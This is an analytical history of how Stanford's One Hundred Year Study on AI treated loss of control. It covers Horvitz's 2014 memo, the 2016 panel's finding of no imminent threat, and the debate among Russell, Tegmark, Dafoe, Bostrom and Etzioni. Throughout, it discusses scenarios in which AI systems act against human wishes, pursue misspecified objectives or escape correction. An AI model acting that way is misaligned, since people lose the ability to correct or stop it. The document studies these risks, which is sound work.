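# Loss of control in Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI: Horvitz's 2014 memo and the 2016 panel's finding

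## What Horvitz's 2014 memo asked about loss of control

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a programme at Stanford University that recruits a panel of experts every five years to assess artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people and society. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, founded it in 2014 and suggested 18 topics for study in a framing memo for the launch. One was the loss of control of AI systems, in which the systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel reported finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Whether the panel disagreed with Horvitz depends first on what he had asked, a question he had been working towards since 2008.

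Horvitz earned a doctorate in 1991 and a medical degree in 1994, both at Stanford, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015). Much of his research concerns how machines can reason and make decisions with limited time and information. When AI100 launched, he ran Microsoft Research's laboratory in Redmond, Washington, and he is now Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, from 2007 to 2009, and AI100 grew out of a panel he set up there.

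### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, write that he meant it largely as a reflection within the field. In the terms of reference, which it published with the *Report from the Panel Chairs*, AAAI asked the members to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence.

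AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 members, including the two chairs. Five of them later served on the 17-member panel that wrote AI100's 2016 report, including the panel's chair, Peter Stone. Four, including Horvitz and the committee's chair, Barbara Grosz, sat on the seven-member committee that gave the panel its task. The five panelists had therefore already discussed Horvitz's question with him in 2009.

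The members worked in three groups. One, on "pace, concerns, control", considered the long-term hopes and fears that the public, futurists and science fiction writers have about AI. The second looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy and the criminal use of AI. The third dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes serious, unforeseen harm. After several months of email and telephone calls, most of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

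Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised the results that August in an interim report of a few pages. They wrote that the panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves, which would in turn design still more intelligent ones. It was equally sceptical about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Their summary contains no argument for this scepticism. The closest they come to one is a comparison of the two Asilomar meetings. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power over genetic material and had met during a moratorium on research, whereas AI had advanced gracefully, at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

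The members still agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of a complex system's possible behavior, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence, since only then could anyone estimate how likely each was and what risks it carried. The group also recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Horvitz kept both the call for research and the wish to reassure in his memo five years later.

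Participants have since described opinion as less uniform than the word "overall" suggests. Grosz's slides for the 2015 meeting of the AI conference IJCAI, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed "differences of opinion" within the field about loss of control among the findings. Horvitz's 2016 slides, which have the same title, also noted differences over the rise of superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at most intellectual work. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. He added that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their views, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz wrote his memo at about the time of that shift.

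### How AI100 works

Horvitz concluded from the AAAI panel that its questions were too large for a single sitting. In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) writes that he wanted a programme with "a long gaze into the future" and an archive that later generations could draw on, and that he judged a university the most stable host. He approached Stanford early in 2014, and Stanford accepted in June. A gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz pays for the study, according to domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015), which carried the university's announcement. Horvitz has said the endowment will last "for as long as Stanford exists".

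A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees the programme, and a faculty director at Stanford administers it. Every five years the committee recruits a Study Panel, which in Horvitz's design works for about a year and then publishes its assessments and recommendations. The committee can set each panel's terms of reference, helps to spread the findings and continues its work between reports, providing continuity from one panel to the next. In a slightly longer version of the memo, Horvitz also gave the committee the power to call special studies between the regular ones, so a subject outside a panel's brief could in principle have had its own study. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, now administers AI100, and since 2021 the panels have answered a fixed set of standing questions.

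Under this arrangement, the memo did not bind the Study Panel, which could have left out loss of control without going against any instruction from Horvitz. He wrote that the Standing Committee and the panel would decide on the topics and how to approach them, and he offered 18 of his own as "a sampling". They range from liability law and market design to neuroscience and machine consciousness, far more than one panel could cover in a year. Horvitz also sat on the first Standing Committee, though, and its chair, Grosz, presented the list to the IJCAI audience as the focal topics of the donors' memo.

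### The entry on loss of control

Loss of control is the fourteenth topic in the memo, between "safety and autonomy" and the psychology of people and smart machines. Horvitz wrote that people have worried about losing control of intelligent machines for more than a hundred years, that science fiction has often returned to the theme, and that scientists have also raised the possibility. He then wrote that some "have speculated" that superintelligences could arise that do not act as humans wish and threaten humanity, but he did not say whether he agreed.

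Horvitz distinguished two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In one, machines become uncontrollable by "a slow, insidious course of refinement". In the other, systems evolve faster, towards an intelligence "singularity". Horvitz did not explain why the difference matters, but it affects how loss of control could be prevented. Gradual refinement would give people time to notice a problem, though perhaps no obvious moment to step in. A fast rise might leave no time for correction, so any safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

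Horvitz then asked whether such outcomes are possible and, if so, how they might arise and by what paths. He also asked what people could do in advance to address them or make them less likely, and what research would help us understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He didn't ask for a probability or set a date, and the entry's only reference to time is "one day". His question is therefore much broader than whether a threat is imminent, because a threat that isn't imminent could still be possible.

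Horvitz ended the entry by saying that studying loss of control could reduce anxiety, either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by guiding efforts and policies that make them less likely. He did not address a third case, in which researchers conclude that the danger is real but have no good remedy for it, and an honest report would make readers more anxious.

Horvitz's emphasis on anxiety is plainest where he says that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted". A panel could read this as a reason to study the danger even if its members thought it remote. It could also conclude that the fear itself was the problem, and might then think its job done once it had reassured the public. The AAAI panel had recommended something close to that in 2009.

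### What pulls the other way

Earlier in the memo, Horvitz wrote that hospitals, schools and transport systems were slow to adopt AI methods that already worked, and that money and lives were being lost as a result. He expected that such missed opportunities "will likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some had voiced about AI in general, which included loss of control. He gave no figures, and the comparison is awkward because it sets a harm that was happening in 2014 against harms that might never happen or might be very large. It does show the order of his priorities. Under the third topic in his list, slow adoption, he wrote of an "urgent need" to understand how to speed things up, but he used no such word about loss of control.

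Loss of control also comes up by name, or close to it, in three neighbouring topics, and Horvitz treated it differently in each. Under "safety and autonomy" he treated it as an engineering matter. He asked how designers could specify safe behaviour for an autonomous system and verify that the system keeps to it, how the system could behave properly in unforeseen situations, and whether it could detect when it had too little knowledge to act and turn to people for help. He suggested theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as tools. He recalled that the AAAI panel had reviewed work on more formal versions of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules novelist Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. He noted that advances in this area would have implications for concerns about loss of control. This work is useful even without a superintelligence, and people were already doing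 some of it in 2014, so a panel that examined verification would have been covering part of the loss-of-control question under another name.

Under psychology, Horvitz asked what lies behind people's anxieties about machines over the centuries, and their fears of "superintelligences" in particular, and how popular media and stories feed them. He proposed experiments that simulate future machines, so that psychologists could study people's reactions before such machines exist. Under communication and outreach, he warned that anxiety about loss of control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or even shut down research that would have benefited humankind. He also asked what education would help non-experts judge the state of the field.

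Horvitz seems, from these passages, to have been at least as worried about fear of the machines as about the machines themselves. In 2015, Grosz listed all 18 topics and gave six of them their own slides. Those six included the safety of autonomous systems and communication, which covered the danger that anxiety might halt research, but they did not include loss of control. But she planned an exercise in which one group of the audience would identify a costly or catastrophic outcome of deployed AI systems and ways for the field to make it less likely.

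### Horvitz's own answer, up to 2015

Horvitz gave his personal view publicly within weeks of the launch. Stephen Hawking had just said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk had called AI the biggest existential threat. Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then AAAI's president, replied to such warnings on 26 January 2015 in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015). Newspapers focused on the essay's statement that doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

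That same month Horvitz received AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize, and in a video interview about it he addressed the fear that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quoted him as saying, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He went on to say that people would be "very proactive" in how they field AI systems. His prediction therefore depends on people taking precautions that work, and is weaker than a claim that machines could never escape control. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'*, reprinted from the Guardian, left out the remark about being proactive but quoted his call for vigilance, which comes from a written reflection on the prize. There Horvitz asked for assurance that systems in high-stakes settings would behave safely "and in accordance with our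 goals", even in unforeseen situations.

Readers disagreed at once about where he and Dietterich stood. On the forum LessWrong, one user complained in a post now headed *(misleading title removed)* that the two did not engage with the idea that superintelligence makes the control problem qualitatively harder, and suspected that they did not believe in superintelligence at all. A commenter objected that the post had cut off the "science fiction" passage mid-paragraph. In the essay's next sentence, Horvitz and Dietterich wrote that there was still "a great deal of work" to do on the risks of relying on AI. In another reply, a reader pointed out that both men were among the first signatories of that month's open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The original complaint still had some merit, because the essay described work on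 programming errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow commands too literally, which are all problems of machines much like those of 2015.

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) dealt with loss of control more directly that October in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, a revised version published in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. They replaced the line about science fiction with a statement that computer scientists must continue to investigate how people might lose control of intelligent machines, by whatever route, "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and distant. They still doubted that a machine could cause an intelligence explosion by repeatedly redesigning itself to be smarter, because computational complexity limits how efficiently any algorithm can learn and reason. But they conceded that nobody had explored the matter formally, and that self-design might still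 produce significant jumps in ability.

In the article, Horvitz and Dietterich also went beyond the 2014 memo, in which Horvitz had tied loss of control to superintelligence. They imagined an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise biological molecules, running without careful human oversight. Such a system, they wrote, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". They called for deeper study of whether superintelligence "or other pathways" could lead to even temporary losses of control. If the study found a significant risk, they wrote, researchers would have to develop and adopt safety practices to neutralise or minimise it.

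The priorities were in the same order as in the memo. Directly after the sentence on loss of control, the two wrote that, "more importantly", the field should concentrate on near-term challenges. Most of the article covers five of these: bugs, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, the handover of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. In a summary for Microsoft, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*, Linn quoted the sentence on loss of control in full and then named fear as another risk to consider.

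Dietterich and Horvitz also said that long-term concerns might be studied through focused research, meetings and special efforts such as the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 and the One Hundred Year Study (AI100). By the time the article appeared, AI100's Standing Committee had already written the charge for the study's first panel.

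## How the 2016 panel was charged and what it concluded

### From 18 topics to one city

When AI100 launched in December 2014, the Standing Committee expected to have several years to shape the project, bring in scholars from the social sciences and humanities, and choose a subject. Grosz and Stone write that within a few months AI was entering daily life and attracting public scrutiny too quickly for the committee to wait that long. The committee shortened the schedule, wrote the charge in the summer of 2015, and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to chair the panel.

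The committee considered surveying the whole field, studying one technology such as machine learning, or studying one area of use such as healthcare. It instead chose a theme, "AI and Life in 2030", because its members expected AI's many uses to affect one another and to come together in the lives of city residents. They then narrowed the study to a typical North American city because the panel would not have time to cover cities elsewhere adequately.

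Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015), in *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*, asked the panel to identify possible advances over the next 15 years and their likely influence on daily life, and to help improve the results through AI system design and policy. Their abstract lists ten aspects of daily life that AI was likely to affect, from transport and healthcare to people's perception of themselves, but does not list loss of control. The committee did warn that "surprises are also likely", including unanticipated AI abilities, and a panel interested in loss of control could have taken that as an invitation to address it.

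Horvitz was one of the seven people who wrote the charge, which left out a question he had posed the year before. Neither the committee, in its preface to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, nor Grosz and Stone explain why. The 15-year horizon is probably much of the reason. With a new panel every five years, the committee could also leave a topic for later with little risk if the danger was remote, but Horvitz had wanted someone to study, among other things, whether it was.

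The committee did explain why it left out military uses, which it thought lay outside a study of life in North American cities. It added that it did not mean to play down the need to monitor AI in warfare, including "potentially destabilizing developments". Grosz's slides for the 2015 IJCAI meeting had still listed "public safety and defense" as a possible domain. The exclusion affects the question of control because Dietterich and Horvitz thought a machine could be dangerous without being especially intelligent, for example if it were an autonomous system with access to weapons.

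### How the panel worked

Thirteen of the 17 members worked at universities, and the other four at companies or research institutes. Fourteen were based in the United States. Most were AI researchers, but the panel also included an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and a law professor, Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Grosz and Stone concede that the short schedule left the panel less diverse in geography and field than they had wanted. *Interim Executive Summary of Study Panel Report* (Stone, 2016), released for a meeting between Stanford and the White House that June, described the members as "AI experts and informed outsiders".

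The panel started work in the autumn of 2015 with a series of online brainstorming sessions. According to Grosz and Stone, the members were looking for the domains, or economic sectors, in which AI seemed most likely to affect cities over the following 15 years. They settled on eight: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. For each they reviewed the previous 15 years and then looked 15 years ahead. They drafted sections of the report during one full day of writing at AAAI's conference in February 2016, revised them over the following months, and met for the last time that July at IJCAI. (Grosz and Stone date this last meeting to 2017, which must be a slip, since the report came out on 1 September 2016. IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*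 (2016) gives the conference's dates as 9–15 July 2016.)

The panel organised its search by economic sector, so it was unlikely to turn up loss of control, which belongs to no single sector. The panel could still have addressed the subject in the report's last section, on policy, where it discusses issues that affect multiple domains, such as privacy and legal liability.

The members also deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a balanced and sober assessment. This rule was practical for a short project, but it meant discounting views because of their conclusions, regardless of the reasoning behind them. The view that superintelligence is possible and dangerous could be discounted on both counts, because it is optimistic about the technology and pessimistic about its effects.

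The panel and the committee may have disagreed. In the acknowledgments, the panel thanked Grosz for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees", but it didn't say what any disagreement was about, so this isn't evidence that Horvitz pressed for more on loss of control.

### No "imminent" threat

Five of the panel's claims in the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence bear on loss of control, and the support for them varies widely. The report has an executive summary, a core of some 40 pages, and an overview of about five pages that is meant to summarise the core. At the July meeting, the panel members picked out the report's main messages, which appear in its margins. These include the specialised nature of AI systems and the harm that poorly informed regulation could do. The finding about an imminent threat is not one of them and appears only in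 the executive summary.

The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an *imminent* threat to humankind. This does not rule out a threat after 2030, or reason to be concerned about one in 2016 if the precautions would take decades to develop. A reader could therefore accept the finding and still think Horvitz's question open. GeekWire included this time limit when it told its readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising "at least for the next 15 years".

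Apparently as its reason for the finding, the panel wrote that no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" existed or were likely in the near future. It did not define the phrase, but presumably meant machines that keep pursuing their own aims for a long time without people renewing them. This was a fair description of 2016. The most striking recent success in the report is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human champion at the board game Go, and its aim was to win the game it was playing.

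The inference from there to the absence of a threat is weaker, because a machine doesn't need lasting aims of its own to act against people's wishes. It could pursue a goal that people specified badly, or do serious damage within minutes. The panel came closest to addressing this in the overview, where it thought it unlikely that near-term systems would "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", then turned to the harm that people might do with AI. A third case, in which a machine does harm because its designers made a mistake, is the most relevant to control.

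The core of the report does not discuss whether machines might acquire lasting goals. The closest it comes is a short account of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which sequence of decisions works best. The panel expected this method to help AI move further into taking actions in the real world, but did not discuss what sort of goals such systems might come to pursue.

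### Specialised systems

The panel's best-supported claim is that AI systems are specialised. It wrote that each application takes "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". It found no evidence that a "general purpose" AI existed at the time, meaning a single system that could do many kinds of task without people building it separately for each.

The chapters on the eight domains support this, since success in one area had not carried over to others. In 2004 no team completed a desert course for driverless cars set by DARPA, the US defence research agency, but by 2016 Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles. Home robots had advanced little beyond vacuum cleaners, though one company's model had sold in the millions. Software had become good at labelling photographs from the web but lagged behind on medical scans, where it is difficult to judge whether a slightly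 darker smudge on a liver might be cancer. Privacy rules also make it hard for hospitals to pool their data.

The panel's finding is hard to fault as an account of 2016 but weaker as a guide to what came next. The panel described how deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data, had transformed computer vision and was making progress in speech and language. It also mentioned transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned in one setting to learn faster in another. Both suggest that one method might eventually handle many tasks. The panel instead expected the "inevitable limitations" of pure deep learning to bring back some older approaches. It didn't estimate when a general-purpose system might arrive, and two years later Grosz and Stone still wrote that the idea "remains science fiction".

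Specialisation is also only a partial protection. If every system is good at only one thing, no machine can surpass people in every field, and loss of control through superintelligence is not a danger for now. But a specialised system in a sensitive place, such as a high-speed trading program on a stock exchange, could still do damage before anyone stopped it.

### Superhuman robots

At the start of the overview, the panel contrasted AI with its portrayal in films and wrote that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible". The committee had asked about 15 years in a North American city, so the claim about the horizon fits the charge if the horizon is 2030. But the claim that such robots are probably impossible has no time limit and goes beyond what the committee asked.

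The panel gives no argument for that judgement in the report, and other passages lend it little support. The policy section predicts that AI will advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, but this concerns the speed of progress and sets no upper limit on it. The chapter on home robots describes how expensive and difficult reliable hardware is, which is a good reason to expect few robots by 2030 but weak evidence about 2100. AI systems were specialised in 2016, but that doesn't show that later ones will be.

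The panel placed calculators, animal brains, Go programs and people on a single spectrum of intelligence. It wrote that a calculator and a human brain differ "not [in] kind, but [in] scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality". It granted the brain "no special status" and noted that many systems already exceeded human intelligence, at least in speed. This account counts against the view that machines will probably never surpass people on the other measures as well, so anyone who holds both needs a further reason. There may be one, such as the limit from computational complexity that Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed as the panel was starting work, but the panel did not offer it.

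How much the sentence contradicts Horvitz depends on how literally one reads it. Horvitz could have agreed that "a race of superhuman robots", an image from the cinema, was far-fetched, since a superintelligence need not have a body or belong to a race. But the panel never discussed the more serious version of the idea. The report does not contain the words "superintelligence", "intelligence explosion" or "loss of control", so this sentence is the only evidence it gives of the panel's view on them.

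### Fear and regulation

The panel warned several times that fear of AI could do harm, most emphatically here. If society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", it wrote, missteps "will result" that slow the technology down or drive it underground, impeding work on making it safe and reliable. Horvitz had asked how anxiety might slow research. The panel predicted that it would, and added that safety research would suffer too.

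The mechanism is plausible, because outsiders can hardly test systems that developers keep hidden. But the panel gave no example of it from AI or any other technology. It came closest when it recommended removing obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social impacts of AI. Two American laws, on computer fraud and on breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted material, left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take apart companies' AI systems to evaluate them. These laws did hinder independent scrutiny, but neither arose from a fear of AI.

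The panel did have evidence on regulation, from a study of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. Deirdre Mulligan, one of the study's two authors, sat on the Standing Committee. Companies in Spain and France, where the rules were strict and detailed, had concentrated on avoiding fines. Those in the United States and Germany, where the goals were vaguer but the authorities demanded openness and enforced the law, had hired specialists and changed their practices. The panel wanted AI regulation to follow the second model.

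The panel opposed rules for "AI" in general because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ from one domain to another. It wrote that various industries would need their own appropriate rules, so its argument doesn't support leaving AI unregulated. This approach makes sense for cars and medical devices but fits loss of control less well, because a system that people could no longer correct might not stay within one regulator's field. The panel did not consider that difficulty.

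### The memo's questions and the report

The panel wrote about safety, although it never discussed loss of control by name. It noted that a robot learning by trial and error must be able to explore without harming itself or others. It asked how to certify that a surgical robot is competent, and recommended that governments acquire enough expertise to assess safety. It also pointed out that AI might behave in ways its designers did not expect, but its concern there was legal. Courts normally compensate only for foreseeable injuries, so the victim might be left to bear the cost.

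The most concrete passage is about cars that drive themselves but rely on a person to take over in an emergency. The panel wrote that as drivers come to trust the car, they are likely to pay less attention to the road and so become "less reliable when they are most needed". The first death involving such a car, a few months before the report came out, had made the problem more pressing. The panel reasoned carefully about this small-scale loss of control.

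The panel said less about the methods Horvitz had suggested for making autonomous systems safe. One was theorem proving, in which a computer proves a statement by logical steps, for instance that a program will never do a certain thing. The panel mentioned theorem proving only as a technique that researchers were paying less attention to because data-driven methods had displaced it. The panel did not point out that, if so, a main tool on Horvitz's list was falling out of use for the systems then spreading fastest.

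The table sets Horvitz's questions about control, safety and public anxiety beside what the panel wrote.

| Horvitz's question in 2014 | What the panel wrote in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Is a dangerous loss of control possible? | A race of superhuman robots is probably not possible | Asserted without argument |
| Could it come through a fast rise in machine intelligence? | AI will advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique | Asserted with little argument |
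| Could it come through slow refinement? | Nothing | Not taken up |
| What could people do in advance to make it less likely? | General advice on expertise, outside testing and research funding | Not taken up directly |
| What research would help us understand a dangerous superintelligence? | Nothing | Not taken up |
| How can designers specify and verify safe behaviour? | Remarks on testing, certification and software standards | Partly answered |
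| How can systems cope with unforeseen situations and turn to people for help? | Robots must explore safely, and drivers may not be ready to take over | Partly answered |
| Might anxiety slow or stop useful research? | Yes, including research on safety | Asserted without evidence |
| What education would help non-experts? | Governments at all levels should acquire expertise in AI | Answered for officials |

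The report contains evidence against the panel's forecast of how fast AI would progress. The panel described the advance of driverless cars between 2004 and 2012 as "speedy and surprising", and acknowledged that small improvements in technique, computing power or data can occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". It had also read the committee's warning about surprises.

Even if the forecast was right, it is reassuring only about a fast rise. In Horvitz's other scenario, people lose control of machines through slow refinement, and for most of that time an observer would see the useful systems the panel predicted, improving each year and taking on more critical work. The panel thought gradual progress would make it easier for people to adapt, but that depends on people noticing when they are handing over more control than they can take back. The drivers who stop watching the road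 suggest that they may not notice.

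## Criticism of the 2016 finding and the replies to it

### The finding in the press

The press covered the 2016 report widely, and Grosz and Stone list the New York Times, NPR and the BBC among the outlets. Several journalists presented the panel's finding as reassurance about killer robots. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* told readers to "take a breath and forget about robot attacks", at least for now. Georgia Tech's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), a notice about one of the university's professors, credited the report with "dispelling many of the doomsday prophecies" of popular culture.

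These writers mostly kept the time limit, as GeekWire did with its 15 years, but they replaced the panel's threat to humankind, which could take many forms, with a robot that wants to kill its makers. The panel had encouraged this change by contrasting AI with its portrayal in films, and Stone responded to that version of the fear when he spoke to reporters. Digital Trends quotes him on people who worry that robots will "all of a sudden" and "spontaneously" do things we don't want. Readers reassured on that point would still have learned nothing about machines that do harm by following badly chosen instructions.

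MIT Technology Review ran a longer article on 1 September, the day the report came out, which the web company gotcha! reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Its writer called the report "something of a rebuttal" to alarmist statements about AI, and traced much of the controversy to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had helped persuade Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to speak out. Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel and head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told the magazine that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech professor, welcomed a change from "the so-called experts of doom". The magazine also asked two people who took the long-term danger seriously, and neither was satisfied.

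### What Russell and Tegmark objected to

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had announced that week a new centre for research on AI that stays compatible with human interests. He wrote to the magazine that he agreed with the finding, which he quoted word for word. But he rejected the conclusion "that there is no long-term risk", which he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns.

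Russell's objection depends on whether the panel implied that there was no long-term risk, since it never wrote this. The finding begins "Contrary to the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", which makes it a reply to journalists and leaves open what the panel thought of researchers such as Russell. The panel's claim that a race of superhuman robots is probably not even possible better supports his reading, because if it were true, the best-known long-term danger would largely disappear.

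Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to that claim. He agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but called the claim "controversial", and said some AI researchers thought it "too pessimistic" about what the technology could achieve. He suggested that the panel had dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He gave the magazine no argument that superhuman machines are possible, and the panel had given no argument that they are impossible.

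Russell's distinction matters in practice because the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger might arrive. If a danger is 40 years away and the precautions take 30 years to develop, work has to start within ten years, even though the danger is not imminent. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made this argument in the month AI100 launched. Its two writers expected human-level machines later than AI scientists typically did, but they wanted research to begin anyway because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

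Getting from "not imminent" to "no need to prepare" therefore requires another premise. It could be that precautions will be quick to develop, or that early work would be wasted because nobody can design safeguards for machines that nobody can yet describe. The second argument is serious, and in 2016 it was a fair reason to doubt some of the more detailed proposals. The panel made neither argument, so readers can't tell from its finding whether to begin preparing.

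### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

In March 2016, while the panel was still revising its report, Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey. AAAI sent it anonymously on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The survey had a single question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought we would achieve it.

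Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September, under the headline that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he combined the last two groups. By that count, more than nine in ten of the fellows who replied did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future.

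Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine that autumn. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had asked the experts only about timing and had inferred their views on the threat from their answers. Russell was one of the 80 who had answered "more than 25 years", and so was counted among the experts who saw no danger. Bostrom would have been counted with them, since he had written that the experts in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates.

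This objection is decisive against Etzioni's headline, because an expert can expect superintelligence in 2060 and still be very worried about it. The survey also allowed each fellow only one answer, so a fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within 25 years would still have ticked "more than 25 years". That one-in-five chance could matter more than the fellow's best guess in deciding whether to take precautions.

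Dafoe and Russell preferred the survey that Bostrom had used. He had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would be on balance bad or extremely bad for humanity. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the experts' overall estimate of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The survey addressed the question in dispute, but Dafoe and Russell don't mention how many of the 100 replied, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions on it.

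Dafoe and Russell noted that the two surveys agree on timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents put even a 50% chance of human-level machines more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also overstate the result, because expecting something is weaker than thinking it inevitable, and the question assumed that "we will achieve" superintelligence.

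Still, 60 of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence at some point. This is hard to reconcile with the report Etzioni had just helped to write, in which the panel judged superhuman robots probably impossible. A superintelligence need not be a robot, and the 113 fellows who did not reply may have thought differently. But the survey gives the panel little support on this point, and Tegmark could have cited it as evidence for his side.

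### Why the two sides drew opposite lessons

Etzioni and Russell agreed that superintelligence was probably more than 25 years away. Etzioni thought this gave no reason for alarm, but Dafoe and Russell replied that by the same logic people should also ignore climate change. The comparison supports their point that distance alone is no excuse for inaction, but nothing beyond that, because scientists in 2016 could already measure the climate warming, whereas no one could observe a superintelligence.

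They also cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong, and it is a good answer to anyone who says flatly that a technology is impossible. But it doesn't show how often experts make this mistake, or that AI researchers were making it in 2016.

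Etzioni had complained that the pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense. They wrote that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not overlooking the value of cheap electricity. The comparison works because they treat safety research as part of building the technology. It would not apply to someone who wanted to halt AI, since that would mean giving up the benefits.

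The most important part of the reply is their account of the danger. They saw the risk in deploying, perhaps irreversibly, "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They did not expect a machine to become conscious and turn malevolent. People set the objective, the machine pursues it more effectively than people can foresee, and if the objective is badly stated, people may be unable to correct the result. The panel had found it reassuring that no machines had lasting goals of their own, but on this account their absence does not remove the danger.

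Dafoe and Russell added that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved. This suggests the precautions might take a long time, but a problem can also stay unsolved for 56 years because few people work on it. Wiener stated the problem without knowing how anyone would build the machines, which counts against the idea that early work must wait for them.

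Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted the apology. He maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data, and that his survey had supplied some. He also thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and called this a major concern. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences, but did not answer the objection that his survey question wasn't about risk.

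Bostrom's own language may help explain the misunderstanding. BioEdge's article on the survey quoted him comparing humanity to small children playing with a bomb. "We have little idea when the detonation will occur," he wrote, which supports Dafoe and Russell's point that he did not rely on an early date. But he added that anyone who listened closely to the bomb would hear "a faint ticking sound", which a reader could understandably take to mean that the danger was urgent.

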